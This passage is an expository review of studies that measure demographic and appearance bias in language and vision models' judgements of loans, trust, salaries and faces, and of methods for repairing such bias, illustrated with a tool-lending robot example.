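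## What tests of current models show

Researchers have tested how language models judge people by using written descriptions and pictures instead of volunteers at a counter.

### Relying on a described person

In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, Lerman and Dover asked five models from OpenAI and Google for decisions about a person in five settings. The person was a senior manager at the user's workplace, a friend who needed a business loan, a friend who needed a donation for a new charity, or a trip guide or babysitter the user had found through an advertisement. Each description presented the person as high or low in ability, benevolence and integrity, and gave their sex, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim). These combinations made 144 descriptions, and each model judged each description 12 times in each setting, for 43,200 runs in total.

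In each run, the model first gave a general opinion, such as how likely the friend's business was to succeed. It then named a quantity, such as how many dollars to lend or how many hours to leave a child with the babysitter. In the manager setting, it answered four questions about trust instead of naming a quantity. Finally, it filled in a 17-item questionnaire about the person's ability, benevolence and integrity. About 1,000 people, 200 for each setting, answered the same questions.

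Models and people both rated good descriptions above bad ones, but the models' ratings differed more. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated able managers 3.58 points above less able ones, while people rated them only 1.57 points above. The models' decisions also followed the descriptions more closely. The ratings and personal details together explained 56% to 84% of the variation in the models' babysitting hours, compared with 21% for people. For loans, the figures were 23% to 64% for the models and 4% for people.

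Lerman and Dover conclude that the models are more rigid than people. Part of this contrast comes from the study's design. Each model's figure comes from one system's repeated answers, but each human figure combines answers from 200 people with their own ideas of what a normal loan is. Even if each person applied a fixed rule, the differences between their rules would look like noise.

People also tended to form one overall impression. In the loan setting, their ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.87, compared with 0.48 to 0.72 for the models. The descriptions varied the two qualities independently, so the models' ratings matched them more closely in this respect. People's ratings of the friend resembled the face ratings that Oosterhof and Todorov analysed, in which "trustworthy" mostly reflected general approval.

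### Loans that depend on age, sex and religion

The table shows how each detail changed the recommended loan, in dollars, with the other details and the ratings held fixed. The ability column gives the effect of one rating point multiplied by the average rating gap between able and less able friends. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | High rather than low ability | Man rather than woman | Aged 60 rather than 20 | Jewish rather than Christian | Muslim rather than Christian |
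|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +40,300 | +5,400 | +23,200 | +3,000* | −6,200 |
| GPT-4o mini | +12,800 | +2,700 | +16,600 | +1,700 | −5,000 |
| o3-mini | +45,500 | +7,300 | +34,700 | +13,900 | −600* |
| Gemini 2 Flash | +16,700 | +1,900 | +10,800 | +2,600 | −300* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +27,100 | +7,700 | +14,500 | +13,100 | +900* |
| People | +6,600 | −4,300* | −4,200* | +4,500* | +3,700* |

All five models advised lending more to men than to women, by about $5,000 on average. Age had a larger effect than sex or religion in every model. Being 60 instead of 20 helped a founder more than half as much as being capable did, and GPT-4o mini gave age more weight than ability. Age may be partly relevant, since an older founder may have savings to fall back on, but it is harder to find such a reason for sex and religion.

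Donations, the other money decision, also depended on age, but the size of the effect varied widely between models. GPT-5 gave a 60-year-old founder $107 more than a 20-year-old, while o3-mini gave $1,684 more. Personal details made little difference for babysitters or, in most models, for trip guides. The main exception was Gemini 2 Flash, which recommended about 18 fewer days with a 60-year-old guide than with a 20-year-old one. In the manager setting, only GPT-4o mini showed a significant demographic effect, of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

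The loan question gave no business plan, requested sum or upper limit, so the model had to choose a dollar figure based on few facts, including age, sex and religion. A five-point scale leaves much less room for such guesses. This could explain why the effects were concentrated in the money decisions, although Lerman and Dover did not test it. A change of models can't fully explain the contrast, because although they used newer versions of Gemini for the manager than for the loan, the three OpenAI models were the same in both settings and showed the same contrast.

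Lerman and Dover also conclude that the models' demographic biases were stronger than people's, but the evidence better supports calling them "more systematic". People lent men $4,300 less than women, while GPT-5 lent men more than women by a slightly larger amount. The loan setting included only about 200 people, so the estimate of their gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero or to show that people were fairer.

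Other features of the design make the dollar amounts hard to apply to a real bank. Each setting used a single wording, and Lerman and Dover note that another might have produced different results. The questionnaire came after the decision in the same conversation, so a model may have adjusted its ratings to fit the sum it had just named. The prompt told the model to return only a number and to make its best guess if it didn't know, so a model that would normally have objected to considering a friend's religion had no way to do so.

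### Clothes, beards and glasses

A photograph gives a model many more details than a short description does. Kolli and colleagues edited one feature at a time in 500 generated faces and showed the results to six open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They dropped edits that were too subtle or that the image generator handled badly, which left 34 features and 15,726 images. For each image, a model chose one word from each of 25 pairs, such as "wealthy" or "poor" and "loyal" or "disloyal".

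About 15 of the features accounted for nearly 80% of the total change in the models' answers. The next table gives the change in the share of favourable answers, in percentage points, averaged over all six models and all 25 judgements.

| Feature added | Young adults | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart casual clothes | +8.1 | +12.6 | +17.2 |
| Formal evening wear | +8.3 | +12.8 | +17.1 |
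| Streetwear | −6.7 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| Worn-out clothes | −17.4 | −17.3 | −14.8 |
| Full beard (men only) | +6.9 | +7.3 | +9.2 |
| Thick-rimmed glasses | +3.3 | +5.4 | +6.5 |
| Messy hair | −5.5 | −6.5 | −6.6 |
| Acne | −6.5 | −5.4 | −3.8 |
| Cap | −1.0 | +0.2 | −1.1 |

Clothing had the largest effects, though the clothed versions also showed the whole body. The same smart casual outfit helped elderly people twice as much as young people. Worn-out clothes hurt people more than business dress helped them, so a test that tried only flattering changes would underestimate how much appearance matters. A cap made almost no difference. Streetwear, perhaps the closest of these styles to the workshop's hoods, hurt young adults but slightly helped the elderly.

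Most of this effect came from judgements about style and money. Averaged over all the features, the share of "stylish" answers rose by about 24 points and the share of "wealthy" answers by about 11. The shares of "trustworthy" (rather than "untrustworthy") and "honest" (rather than "fraudulent") answers barely changed on average. It makes some sense for a model to judge style from clothes, but clothes are weaker evidence of wealth and hardly any evidence of honesty.

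The averages could be near zero even if the models used appearance to judge character, because opposite effects can cancel out, as when a suit raises trust and torn clothes lower it. Kolli and colleagues also measured the size of the changes regardless of direction. The changes were at most half as large for judgements such as trustworthiness, honesty and politeness as for those about status and looks. This is better evidence that character judgements were steadier, but a forced choice, like a yes-or-no lending decision, can hide a small change in the model's estimate. And if a model already answers "trustworthy" all 12 times for a neutral studio portrait, no change in appearance can raise that count.

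Without any edits, the models also judged some kinds of faces more favourably than others. The share of favourable answers varied most with age and body type, and about half as much with ethnicity and sex. The models tended to give less favourable answers about elderly and obese people.

### What a beauty filter does to trust

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) found much larger changes in judgements of trustworthiness. They used photographs of 462 real people in identical clothes with neutral expressions, and a copy of each altered by a popular selfie app's beauty filter. Human raters rated 96.1% of the people more attractive with the filter and nobody less attractive. Seven open models answered 91 either-or questions about every picture.

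The filter significantly changed the answers to 83.8% of the questions, averaged across the models. Among the 33 questions that set a good trait against a bad one, the figure was 92.6%, and almost all of those changes favoured the filtered face. Both percentages include even small effects, so they are a poor measure of effect size. The table gives a better measure for two traits, the share of answers that chose the favourable word, for six of the seven models.

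| Model | "Trustworthy", original | "Trustworthy", filtered | "Honest", original | "Honest", filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 48% | 79% | 67% | 72% |
| Phi 3.5 | 46% | 61% | 83% | 90% |
| DeepSeek | 72% | 80% | 84% | 82% |
| Molmo | 66% | 76% | 62% | 63% |
| Qwen2 | 64% | 78% | 80% | 81% |
| Pixtral | 67% | 87% | 79% | 90% |
| **Average** | **61%** | **77%** | **76%** | **80%** |

In the seventh model, LLaVA 1.5, the share of "trustworthy" answers rose from 76% to 93%. The share of "honest" answers changed much less, and in DeepSeek it fell slightly. This may be because the alternative to "honest" was "sleazy", a word that a model might apply to few faces with or without a filter. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models distinguish between honesty and trustworthiness.

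The beauty filter also raised the share of "happy" answers (rather than "sad") by an average of 21 points across the seven models, although everyone in the photographs had a neutral expression. Gulati and colleagues mention that such filters also make people look younger. The models may therefore have trusted the filtered faces partly because they looked cheerful or young. Oosterhof and Todorov found that people, too, connect happiness with trustworthiness. The filter had a stronger effect on pictures of women than on pictures of men in all seven models, which matches an earlier study of human raters with the same photographs.

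These results seem to conflict with the near-zero average for trustworthiness in Kolli and colleagues' test. Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, since both studies tested Pixtral. A more likely reason is that Gulati and colleagues applied one edit, always in the flattering direction, while Kolli and colleagues averaged over 34 features, some flattering and some not. The original photographs also left more room for change, since only 61% of answers to them were "trustworthy" on average. A selfie filter can shift a model's judgments of character by 15 points or more, an effect that a buyer who read only the later study might miss.

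### The same scene with a different face

Chen and colleagues edited photographs of people at work, altering only the face to change the person's apparent race and sex. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three kinds of question. In the first, the model saw two versions of a photograph and chose which person had the higher income, had more education, or was someone it would feel more comfortable asking for directions in the street. In the second, it saw one picture and picked a salary bracket or level of education. In the third, it acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary in dollars based on the picture and a short biography.

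Of the questions put to the models, whom to ask for directions is the closest to a question about trust. Models tended to choose women for this and men for higher income, so the direction of the bias depended on what the model was judging. The bias was also stronger for income. When choosing between two groups, models picked the favoured group 88% to 93% of the time on average for income, depending on the model, compared with 68% to 79% for directions.

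Judgements about money changed more than judgements about character in three of these studies, which used different methods. Lerman and Dover found large effects on loans and almost none on trust in a manager, and Kolli and colleagues found that edits changed judgements of wealth more than judgements of honesty. One possible reason is that models learn from text and pictures in which income correlates with age, sex and dress, while honesty has no such consistent link to these features. None of the studies tested this. If this explanation is right, models may be most prejudiced where their training data contain a real correlation, as the tool-lending robot was about hoods.

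The results for salary recommendations were much less clear. With all six occupations combined, the face's race had a significant effect on the salaries recommended by Llama but not on those recommended by GPT-5 or Gemini. The face's sex had no significant overall effect for any of the three models. Opposite effects in different occupations can cancel out when the occupations are combined, and Gemini's recommendations varied significantly with race for cooks, nurses and teachers. For GPT-5, only one of 18 tests on single occupations was significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce.

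When GPT-5 had to say which of two people earned more, it chose one group over the other more than nine times in ten for 71% of the pairs of groups. When it had a biography and could name any salary, it showed no clear tendency to give one group higher salaries. But only the income question invited stereotypes, so the difference in results has more than one possible cause.

### Permission to say "cannot tell"

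Most of the tests so far required an answer. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, counted it as a failure if a model answered a question that a face can't settle. They showed eight models 1,505 photographs of real adults and asked 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare, 38 of them multiple-choice. For 21 of the multiple-choice questions, such as whether the person posed a security threat or was in pain, the right answer was "Cannot tell". Most of the others stated the relevant facts. In one, an applicant had the experience and qualifications for the job, and the model had to decide whether to invite the person to an interview. The right answer was yes, regardless of the face.

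In the next table, "right answers" covers all the multiple-choice questions. "Unfounded labels" is the share of answers that assigned a role or condition, such as "nurse" or "suspect", when the model should have chosen "Cannot tell". The last column covers the 31 free-text questions, and another language model decided which of those answers were biased.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Right answers | Unfounded labels | Free text flagged as biased |
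|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 9 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 9 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 | 85.7% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | not public | 77.1% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 65.8% | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| CogVLM | 19 | 62.3% | 30.6% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 | 35.0% | 82.2% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 11 | 21.9% | 99.0% | 14.6% |

Llama-3.2-Vision almost never answered that it couldn't tell. The rate at which it labelled people differed by only 0.7 percentage points between the groups it labelled most and least often. An audit that only compared groups would have given it the best score of the eight models, but would have missed that it was assigning people jobs and illnesses with no evidence.

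Small gaps between groups can also be large in relative terms. InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers about health or medical competence for 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black ones, nine times the rate. In hiring, Qwen2.5-VL gave unfavourable answers for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women. Since the photographs show different people, these gaps may partly reflect expressions or picture quality. Khazaie and colleagues also report no significance tests, and the ratio for InternVL3 is based on very few answers. Differences between the photographs don't undermine the count of unfounded labels, because no photograph of a face could justify such a label.

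GPT-5.2 did worst on hiring, with 67.4% right answers, although most of those questions stated that the person was qualified. The scoring counted any reply that didn't match one of the listed options as wrong, so GPT-5.2 would have lost points if it sometimes refused to judge a candidate from a photograph. The published averages can't show whether it did, but it had by far the lowest rate of biased free text.

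That rate could overstate bias, because some of the free-text questions almost require the model to mention stereotypes. One example is a question about why someone might mistakenly see the person as threatening. If a model names a stereotype in order to call it a mistake, the judging model could wrongly count the answer as biased.

### When the question creates the bias

The beauty-filter study allowed no neutral answer. Gulati and colleagues defend this by arguing that users expect general-purpose models to respond, and that existing biases will show up whether or not a model was designed for such questions. The argument is fair for models like Llama-3.2-Vision, which picked a label 99% of the time even when it could decline. It is weaker for a model like GPT-5.2, which picked a label only 7% of the time when it could decline. Forcing GPT-5.2 to choose might reveal a leaning that would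 rarely affect its answers if it could abstain.

Forcing a choice between two people can also turn a tiny difference in risk estimates into a consistent preference. Suppose a robot puts the risk of a late return at 10.0% for a bare-headed borrower and 10.1% for a hooded one. If asked which of the two is more likely to be late, it will name the hooded borrower every time, a 100% bias against hoods. If asked whether to lend to each of them, with a cutoff of 30%, it will lend to both and show no bias. But if the workshop has only one tool left and both borrowers want it, the hooded borrower will always be refused, as the forced choice predicts. Forced-choice tests therefore suit systems that rank people for a limited number of places, but they exaggerate the bias of systems that judge each person separately.

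Discarding refusals can also distort results, because the remaining answers come from cases in which the model was willing to choose, and these may not be typical. Chen and colleagues dropped 35% of the comparisons about asking for directions, 13% of those about income and 9% of those about education, mostly because of refusals. In the question about directions, the share they kept differed by about 11 percentage points between races. Refusals also matter in real systems, where an applicant whom the model declines to assess may wait longer for a decision.

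Free text doesn't remove these problems, because a model can pass a multiple-choice test and then write something prejudiced. InternVL3 chose the right option 88% of the time, yet the judging model flagged a tenth of its written answers. In one check by Chen and colleagues, requiring a short explanation left a model's choice of salary bracket unchanged 86% of the time and hardly changed the overall distribution of answers.

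A model's rank can also depend on the test. In Kolli and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was the steadiest of six models, and its judgments changed little or not at all in 80% of cases when a person's appearance changed. In another study, it gave unfounded labels about a third of the time even though it could answer "Cannot tell". These results are compatible because a model that gives everyone the same unfounded label would pass the first test but fail the second.

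### Newer and larger models

Model size was a poor predictor of performance in these studies. In *FairLens*, CogVLM had the most parameters of the models whose size is public and got 62% of answers right, while Ovis2.5, with half as many parameters, got 94%. In the beauty-filter study, Phi 3.5 had the lowest share of affected questions and DeepSeek had the highest, although the two models were almost the same size. Kolli and colleagues' results don't support their claim that larger models reacted less to appearance. Pixtral and Gemma 3, both with about 12 billion parameters, reacted more strongly by most measures than Qwen3-VL, which has 8 billion.

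Newer models sometimes did better. With the same edits, Gemma 4's judgements of status and looks changed 42% less than Gemma 3's, and its judgements of personality changed up to 58% less. Gemma 4 was the smaller model, with about 4 billion active parameters, so the improvement probably came from changes in training or design.

GPT-5 recommended a larger bonus for men than the older GPT-4o mini did ($5,400 instead of $2,700), but it also responded far more to ability. As a share of the effect of ability, the bonus for men fell from 21% to 13%, and the penalty for being Muslim fell from 39% to 15%. Whether this is progress depends on how the model is used. If a bank ranks applicants, the relative size matters most, because a stronger response to ability makes religion less likely to decide the order. But for a Muslim applicant who receives a loan, the penalty grew from $5,000 to $6,200.

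There is less evidence about large commercial models than about small open ones, partly for legal reasons. Gulati and colleagues left out models such as GPT-4 because the licences for their photographs prohibit uploading them to a company's servers, and because GPT-4 often refused to answer questions about a single face. The newest commercial model in any of these studies is GPT-5.2, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems now in use.

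A newer model can also do worse than its predecessor. *FairLens* includes legal questions, such as whether someone looks suspicious or more like a criminal than a law-abiding civilian. Qwen2.5-VL answered 83% of them correctly, while its successor, Qwen3-VL, answered 46% correctly.

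## Repairing the data and the model

An owner who finds that a robot relies on hoods to decide whom to trust can change its training records, its training method, or the finished model. The choice depends largely on what else the owner knows, such as who worked nights.

### Deleting the feature

Deleting the hood from the records, a remedy researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails when other features reveal who wears one. Suppose that 18 of the 20 hooded borrowers cycle to work, in equal numbers from each shift, but only one in ten of the others does. The robot no longer records hoods, but it does record bicycles. The expected late rate is 37% for the 26 cyclists (9.6 late returns) and 19% for the other 74 people (14.4 late returns). With a cutoff of 30%, the robot refuses every cyclist, so it still turns away 18 of the 20 hooded borrowers it used to refuse, along with eight cyclists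 who don't wear hoods.

Real records contain many such proxies. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives location as an example, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds the names on CVs. It also points out that a combination of details, such as someone's browsing history, can reveal their sex.

Deleting the proxies as well can make a model less accurate. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), researchers removed sex and race from several datasets and found that classifiers could still predict them from what remained. Models trained without the two features were no fairer. When the researchers also removed closely correlated features from a census dataset, every classifier became less accurate, and some discrimination persisted because of more complicated proxies. The workshop's owner would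 have the same problem. Half of the night workers wear hoods, compared with one in eight day workers, so deleting everything that correlates with hoods would also delete the shift, which is the best clue to lateness.

### Reweighting the records

Instead of deleting anything, the owner can change how much each past case counts in training. Half of the hooded borrowers work nights, compared with an eighth of the others, and the owner can correct for this by giving each hooded borrower the weight

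w = (share of that shift among bare-headed borrowers) / (share of that shift among hooded borrowers)

The weight is 0.125/0.5, or 0.25, for hooded night workers and 0.875/0.5, or 1.75, for hooded day workers. The ten night workers now count as 2.5 people, with two late returns, and the ten day workers count as 17.5, with 1.75 late returns. The hooded late rate is therefore 3.75/20, or 18.75%, the same as for everyone else.

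An owner who doesn't know the shifts could make the overall rates match by giving less weight to hooded borrowers' late returns (0.42) and more to their punctual ones (1.48), but the rates within each shift would not match.

| Late rate in the training data | Hooded night workers | Hooded day workers | All hooded borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Weighted by shift | 80% | 10% | 18.75% |
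| Weighted by outcome to force equality | 53% | 3% | 18.75% |

If the robot later gets access to shift data and trains on the data in the bottom row, it will learn that hooded people are more reliable than bare-headed people on the same shift, so the forced correction will have replaced a prejudice against hoods with one in their favour.

Weighting by shift avoids this, but it doesn't help the robot predict who will be late. A robot that sees only hoods now predicts 18.75% for everyone and lends to all 100 people, 24 of whom return their tools late. Its average squared error on the original records rises from 0.171 to 0.185. If the robot could see shifts at the counter, it wouldn't need the weighting, because the hood already gets no weight when correct shift records are available. The method is most useful when the owner can look up past borrowers' shifts but the robot can't find out new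 borrowers' shifts.

Errors in the records also carry over into the weights. If a random 20% of the shifts are recorded wrongly, the same calculation gives weights of 0.55 and 1.45, and the hooded late rate falls only to 35.6%, which leaves more than 60% of the original gap.

### Training on edited copies

Counterfactual data augmentation doesn't require the shifts. For each borrower, the owner adds a copy with the hood put on or taken off and the outcome unchanged. The training data then contains 100 cases with hoods and 100 without, with 24 late returns in each group, so the hood no longer predicts lateness. A robot that sees only hoods will predict a 24% chance of a late return for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.182.

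In a table of records, this has the same effect as deleting the hood column, and it fails in the same way if the copies keep their bicycles. It is more useful for photographs and text, which have no column to delete. The owner then needs an editing tool that changes only the hood, which is as hard here as in the counterfactual tests of pictures.

One recent version, counterfactual knowledge distillation, finds the edits automatically. An image generator alters each training picture until the network changes its answer, and a person then judges whether the altered picture really shows the new class. If it doesn't, the method adds the picture to the training data with its original label. The network therefore trains on the changes that wrongly affected its answer, and nobody has to identify the misleading feature beforehand.

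Nobody can be sure that they have edited every misleading feature, or that every edit is correct. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) studied both problems in a simplified linear model. As the edits covered more misleading features, accuracy in the worst group never fell, but it could fall in other groups. Researchers call such losses the whac-a-mole effect, after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

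Suppose, for example, that a robot gives a borrower +1 for night work and −1 for day work, adds 2 for a hood, subtracts 2 for glasses, and predicts a late return if the total is above zero. A night worker with both a hood and glasses scores +1, and the prediction is correct because the two prejudices cancel out. If the owner trains away the effect of the hood, the same person scores −1 and the robot wrongly trusts him. The robot was already wrong about every bare-headed night worker with glasses, so its worst-group accuracy is no lower than before. Hooded day workers without glasses go from +1 to −1, which corrects the robot's prediction about them.

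Song and colleagues cite a related finding that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on others. The robot in the example only loses the hood that had been hiding its error, and relies on glasses no more than it did before. An owner who sees new mistakes after a repair can't tell from the mistakes alone whether the repair increased reliance on another shortcut or exposed an existing error.

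A wrong edit can do more harm than a missing one. If an editing tool turns a picture of a night worker into one of a day worker but keeps the outcome, the model is trained to treat the worker's shift as irrelevant. Alavi calculated how often an automatic checker can let such edits through before editing does more harm than good, and found that this limit rises as the correct edits cover more shortcuts. But when the training data contained no noise, a single wrong edit could make one kind of linear model ignore the real cause. Neural networks trained on artificial and real images were also sensitive to a checker's mistakes.

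### Protecting the group that does worst

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, is the method Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019 along with their tests on birds and hair colour. It looks for the parameters that minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

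The sum covers the n_g training cases in group g. The method requires a group label for every case. With a large network, it also needs strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the training data. Otherwise the network can memorise the smallest group, as the hair-colour network did with blond men, and a low training loss then doesn't guarantee a low loss on new cases.

Suppose the owner groups past borrowers by hood and shift, but the robot at the counter still sees only hoods. If it predicts a risk of p, its average squared error is 0.16 + (p − 0.8)² for night workers and 0.09 + (p − 0.1)² for day workers. The larger of these two errors is smallest when p is 0.5, with or without a hood. The hood no longer affects the prediction, but the robot now puts everyone's risk at 50% and refuses them all.

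Minimising the worst group's loss may not make a robot treat people fairly, even if it has data on their shifts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns of trouble when one group's outcomes are much noisier than another's. Even the best possible prediction for night workers has an error of 0.16, and day workers' error stays within that for any prediction up to 36%. The robot could therefore predict 35% for hooded day workers and 10% for bare-headed ones, refuse only those with hoods, and still minimise the worst group's loss.

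### When the groups are unknown

Many organisations have no group labels. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) notes that US law prohibits using race as an input to consumer lending models, and that many large companies choose not to ask customers about it. A common substitute is to guess race from surname and location.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that fairness between guessed groups does not guarantee fairness between the real ones. For example, suppose 18 of 26 cyclists and 2 of the 74 other people wear hoods, but the owner guesses that all the cyclists do and nobody else does. The robot refuses half of each guessed group, which is 13 cyclists and 37 others. If all 13 cyclists have hoods and the 37 others include the two hooded people who don't cycle, the robot refuses 15 of the 20 people with hoods (75%) and 35 of the 80 without (44%).

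Another approach is to guess the groups from a model's mistakes. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the cases the first got wrong. In the workshop, the hood rule misjudges 11 punctual borrowers with hoods and 15 late ones without. These 26 people include 17 of the 20 whose shift is the opposite of what the hood suggests, so the guess is good. But the other nine are people such as the day worker who forgot to return a drill, and giving them extra weight doesn't help the second model.

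Newer methods can do about as well as those that use real group labels. The method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts the training cases into groups by itself. It scored slightly higher than Group DRO on a set of medical images and was competitive on most of the other tests, but did worse on one.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a neural network combines the features that earlier layers compute. A biased network may have learned both the real cause and the shortcut, and give the shortcut too much weight only in this last layer. Last-layer retraining keeps the earlier layers unchanged and trains a new last layer on data held back from the original training. The best-known version, deep feature reweighting, uses the same number of cases from each group. In the workshop, that could mean ten borrowers for each combination of hood and shift.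 Hooded and bare-headed people in this set would be late equally often, so the hood would not help the new layer predict lateness.

The method takes little computation because it retrains only a small part of the network, and the owner needs group labels only for the data held back. Earlier studies found that it sometimes helped even when that data was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason. They first suspected neural collapse, in which a network's internal descriptions of all the training cases in a class become nearly identical, but they found no strong evidence of it within the usual training time.

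Hill and colleagues then varied the number of minority cases from 5% to 100% of the number of majority cases, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining improved the network significantly only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data, and made it worse when the retraining data was less balanced. They also explain some of the earlier successes. On the bird pictures, the retraining data had come from a better balanced set. On the hair-colour task, an unsuitable method of balancing the classes had weakened the original network, which left more room for improvement.

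Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers have discarded. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that earlier layers were often far more useful than the last ones when conditions changed. With gradient starvation, a network can learn about hoods so early that it never learns about shifts. Retraining on a balanced set of 40 borrowers can then only teach the last layer to ignore hoods.

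### Removing information about the feature

Adversarial training tries to remove the feature from the network's internal activity altogether. A second model, the adversary, tries to predict from that activity who wears a hood, while the main network learns to predict lateness and to make the adversary fail:

min over θ of max over φ of [ L_task(θ) − λ·L_adv(θ, φ) ]

Here θ and φ are the parameters of the main network and the adversary, L_task and L_adv are their losses, and λ sets how much the adversary's failure counts. With a high λ, training can remove too much information. An adversary can predict hoods better than chance from the shift alone, so removing all information about hoods also requires removing information about shifts. In the workshop, the network would then predict 24% for everybody.

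Two more targeted methods use the direction in the network's activity that separates cases with the feature from cases without it. Projection moves every case to the same position along that direction, as in the ablation test. A penalty leaves the information in place but increases the loss when small movements along that direction change the answer. As in the ablation test, the direction has to come from suitable comparisons, here between cases with the same outcome. Even then, projection can damage the model if its internal representations of the hood and the shift overlap.

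### A comparison on small image networks

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five of these repairs under difficult conditions. Most of the tests used only 800 training pictures, eight of them from each minority group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in five of the nine tests. The misleading feature alone gives the right answer for 98% of the training pictures in the "strong" versions and 74% in the "weaker" versions.

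| Task and misleading feature | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; watermark (strong) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Smiling; watermark (weaker) | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair; sex (strong) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Blond hair; sex (weaker) | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
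| Cancer; colour of the scan (weaker) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| **Average of all nine tests** | **22.3%** | **35.8%** | **48.4%** | **47.9%** | **60.5%** | **63.4%** |

Edited pictures worked best on average, but only this method had help from a second network. Delzer and Bender used that network, which was free of the misleading pattern, to judge the edits in place of a human expert. The method also took the most computation. Last-layer retraining had no fresh data and had to reuse 32 pictures in most tests. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network that was already biased, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

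The figures for single tests are also unstable, because most of the validation sets for choosing between versions of a repaired network contained only two pictures from each minority group, so accuracy on each of those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with guesses made by grouping similar attribution maps, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the strong watermark test rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, which is hard to explain except by luck. For hair colour, this method produced no usable labels, because a person's sex affects many parts of a picture. A prejudice based on something as complex as a face would probably be just as hard to label this way.

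It isn't clear how well these results carry over to large pretrained models. Delzer and Bender trained their networks from scratch. Hill and colleagues used BERT and ResNet-50, an image network from 2015. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used the same two models, so even recent comparisons leave out the kind of model a bank might use to read loan applications. Work on large language models has concentrated on changing a finished model's activity or instructions.

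### Editing a language model's activity

To reduce bias in hiring decisions, Karvonen and Marks used the operation that moves every case to the midpoint between two groups. They used invented cases to find one direction for race and one for sex in each layer of four open models. They then applied the edit to every piece of text in every layer while the model read a CV. Before the edit, the models' interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by up to 11 percentage points. Afterwards, the difference was usually below one point and never above 2.5.

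Using the midpoint rather than zero matters. In early trials, setting the value along the direction to zero worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the earlier example, where the two groups averaged 3 and 1, the later layers may rarely receive a value of zero, while 2 is an ordinary value. The largest drop after the midpoint edit was 3.7 points, for one Gemma-3 model on a test of knowledge. The other Gemma-3 model lost 1.1 points, and Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B lost less than half a point. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

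An owner can use this repair without knowing which group a model favours. That was an advantage here, because the models favoured Black candidates and women, and correcting for the opposite bias would have widened the gap. But the owner needs access to the model's internal activity, so Karvonen and Marks could not try the edit on the commercial models in which they had also found bias. They also limited the study to two races and two sexes. A bank would need a separate direction for each feature it wanted to neutralise, and couldn't compute one for a feature it had never thought of.

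According to *DSO* (2025), earlier editing methods reduced links between sex and occupation only modestly in language models and were ineffective in models that also take images. The paper's method learns which small changes to make by optimising the result directly, and it worked in both kinds of model.

An edit can also change a model's output without removing the information behind it. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), researchers edited the activity of Llama-2-7B, an older open model, so that it would treat a text about a man as one about a woman, or the reverse. A probe could recover the original sex 78.1% of the time before the edit and 89% to 99% of the time after edits with three existing methods, probably because each method moved texts in a direction that depended on the original sex, which left a trace. A more thorough method reduced the figure to 63.3%,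 but it also removed some information about the person's profession, lowering a probe's accuracy at identifying it from 56.2% to 49.5%.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest repair is to tell a language model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With these instructions, Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates still rose from 2 to 11 percentage points when the prompt described a real company, and three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

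Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in the company's description were interacting with the instructions, but removing them left the gaps about the same. The gaps also varied with the wording of the instruction, and some combinations of model, company and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points. Every prompt told the models to avoid bias, so the experiment shows that the instructions didn't prevent the gaps, but not whether they made them smaller or larger.

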